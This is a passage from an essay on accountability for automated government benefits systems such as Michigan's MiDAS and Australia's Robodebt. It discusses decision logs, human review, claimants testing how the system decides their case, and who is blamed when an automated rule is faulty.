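Michigan's stage-by-stage log did not help claimants while MiDAS was running, which supports the objection that agencies will collect records and never read them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend giving senior staff dashboards that show sudden changes, such as a surge in one type of notice, along with the time and technical help to investigate. They also suggest that agencies consider presuming applicants qualify when they can't review their system's decisions promptly. This presumption would give managers a strong reason to read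 the log, but it would also lead to some overpayments, so states trying to lower their food aid error rates would probably resist it.

Putting a person in charge of each decision is not a sufficient safeguard. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that there is little research on what works in benefits offices, but they cite experiments in which people followed an algorithm's bad advice despite evidence that it was wrong. The effect was weaker when people made their own judgment before seeing the advice, a change an agency could easily test. In Michigan, the reversal rate was lower for cases referred to investigators, 44% compared with 85%. This is weak evidence for human review, because those may have been different kinds of cases, and staff could apply the same decision rules as the software.

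Giving claimants access to the records can also shift the work of reviewing them onto the people least able to do it. A parent who receives 200 pages of logs may not have time to read them. Benefits claimants often have no lawyer, struggle to reach the agency by phone and face formal hearing procedures. Even at a hearing, officers often defer to the algorithm, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban.

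Stewart proposes a simpler tool called counterfactual interrogation. Within 30 days of a decision, a person could ask to submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the system and see whether the outcome changed. The organization would have to use the version of the system that made the original decision, and if it had not kept that version, the law would presume in the person's favor. Suppose the parent who was denied food aid under release 42 received a letter that gave only "income too high" as the reason. The parent could test incomes between $2,300 and $2,700, halving the range each time, and find the $2,500 cutoff to the nearest dollar in about nine tries. They could then compare it with the published limit of $2,900.

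Few people would think of doing this on their own. Stewart accepts that most would need help, and suggests publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that run on request. The proposal would also let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems, so that cheats can't learn how to avoid detection. People accused by MiDAS would therefore have needed a representative to test it, but many had trouble even finding out that they had been accused.

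A right to test or inspect should therefore add to the agency's own duties without replacing them. Once the agency knows that it denied one household under the wrong limit, it can find the others with far less effort than each would need to prove its own case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would also pay benefit recipients to take a formal role in oversight, with power to demand information from agencies and contractors, which could let a few trained recipients examine a system on behalf of thousands.

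### Blame and legitimacy

A log that names the caseworker on every file makes it easy to blame that caseworker. The records in *Cahoo* include the usernames of the examiners who opened the fraud cases, but those examiners had not written the rule that treated a missing answer as proof of fraud. The consulting firm CSG suggested to MiDAS's designers that examiners review the system's recommendations and send any contrary decision to a manager for approval. That extra step could have discouraged examiners from disagreeing with the system. The agency did not adopt even this limited review for the cases that MiDAS decided on its own.

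Agencies should record decisions about the system itself as carefully as the benefits decisions made with it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that if a tool regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too few hours of care, senior staff should correct the tool instead of expecting caseworkers to adjust one case after another. The change log should identify who approved the faulty rule, and managers should use override records to improve the system. Some caseworkers act carelessly or dishonestly, so an agency can't promise never to use the log against staff, but it can require evidence from the case itself before it disciplines anyone.

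Good records can make a bad system look respectable, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A vendor could cite a complete audit trail to sell software that no agency should use. Stewart raises a similar concern, citing research on how formal procedures can legitimize existing practices without changing them. If Robodebt had produced a perfect log, every entry would have shown that the system calculated the debt as designed.

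Refusing to keep records would not have stopped Robodebt either, and in Idaho the records helped to end a bad formula. But an agency should decide whether to automate a task before it decides how to log it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that software is often poorly suited to questions of judgment, such as whether someone needs a service or intended to deceive. They want agencies to publish regular reports on each system and use them to reconsider whether to keep it. As a legal aid lawyer, De Liban challenged an Arkansas algorithm that cut home care for disabled people.

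An agency could apply this advice by opening a system's change log with a public statement of the system's legal authority, attaching the full legal advice and naming the official who accepted it. Robodebt's entry would have had to include the 2014 warning. The agency running MiDAS would have had to explain how software could tell a lie from a mistake, which it could not do.
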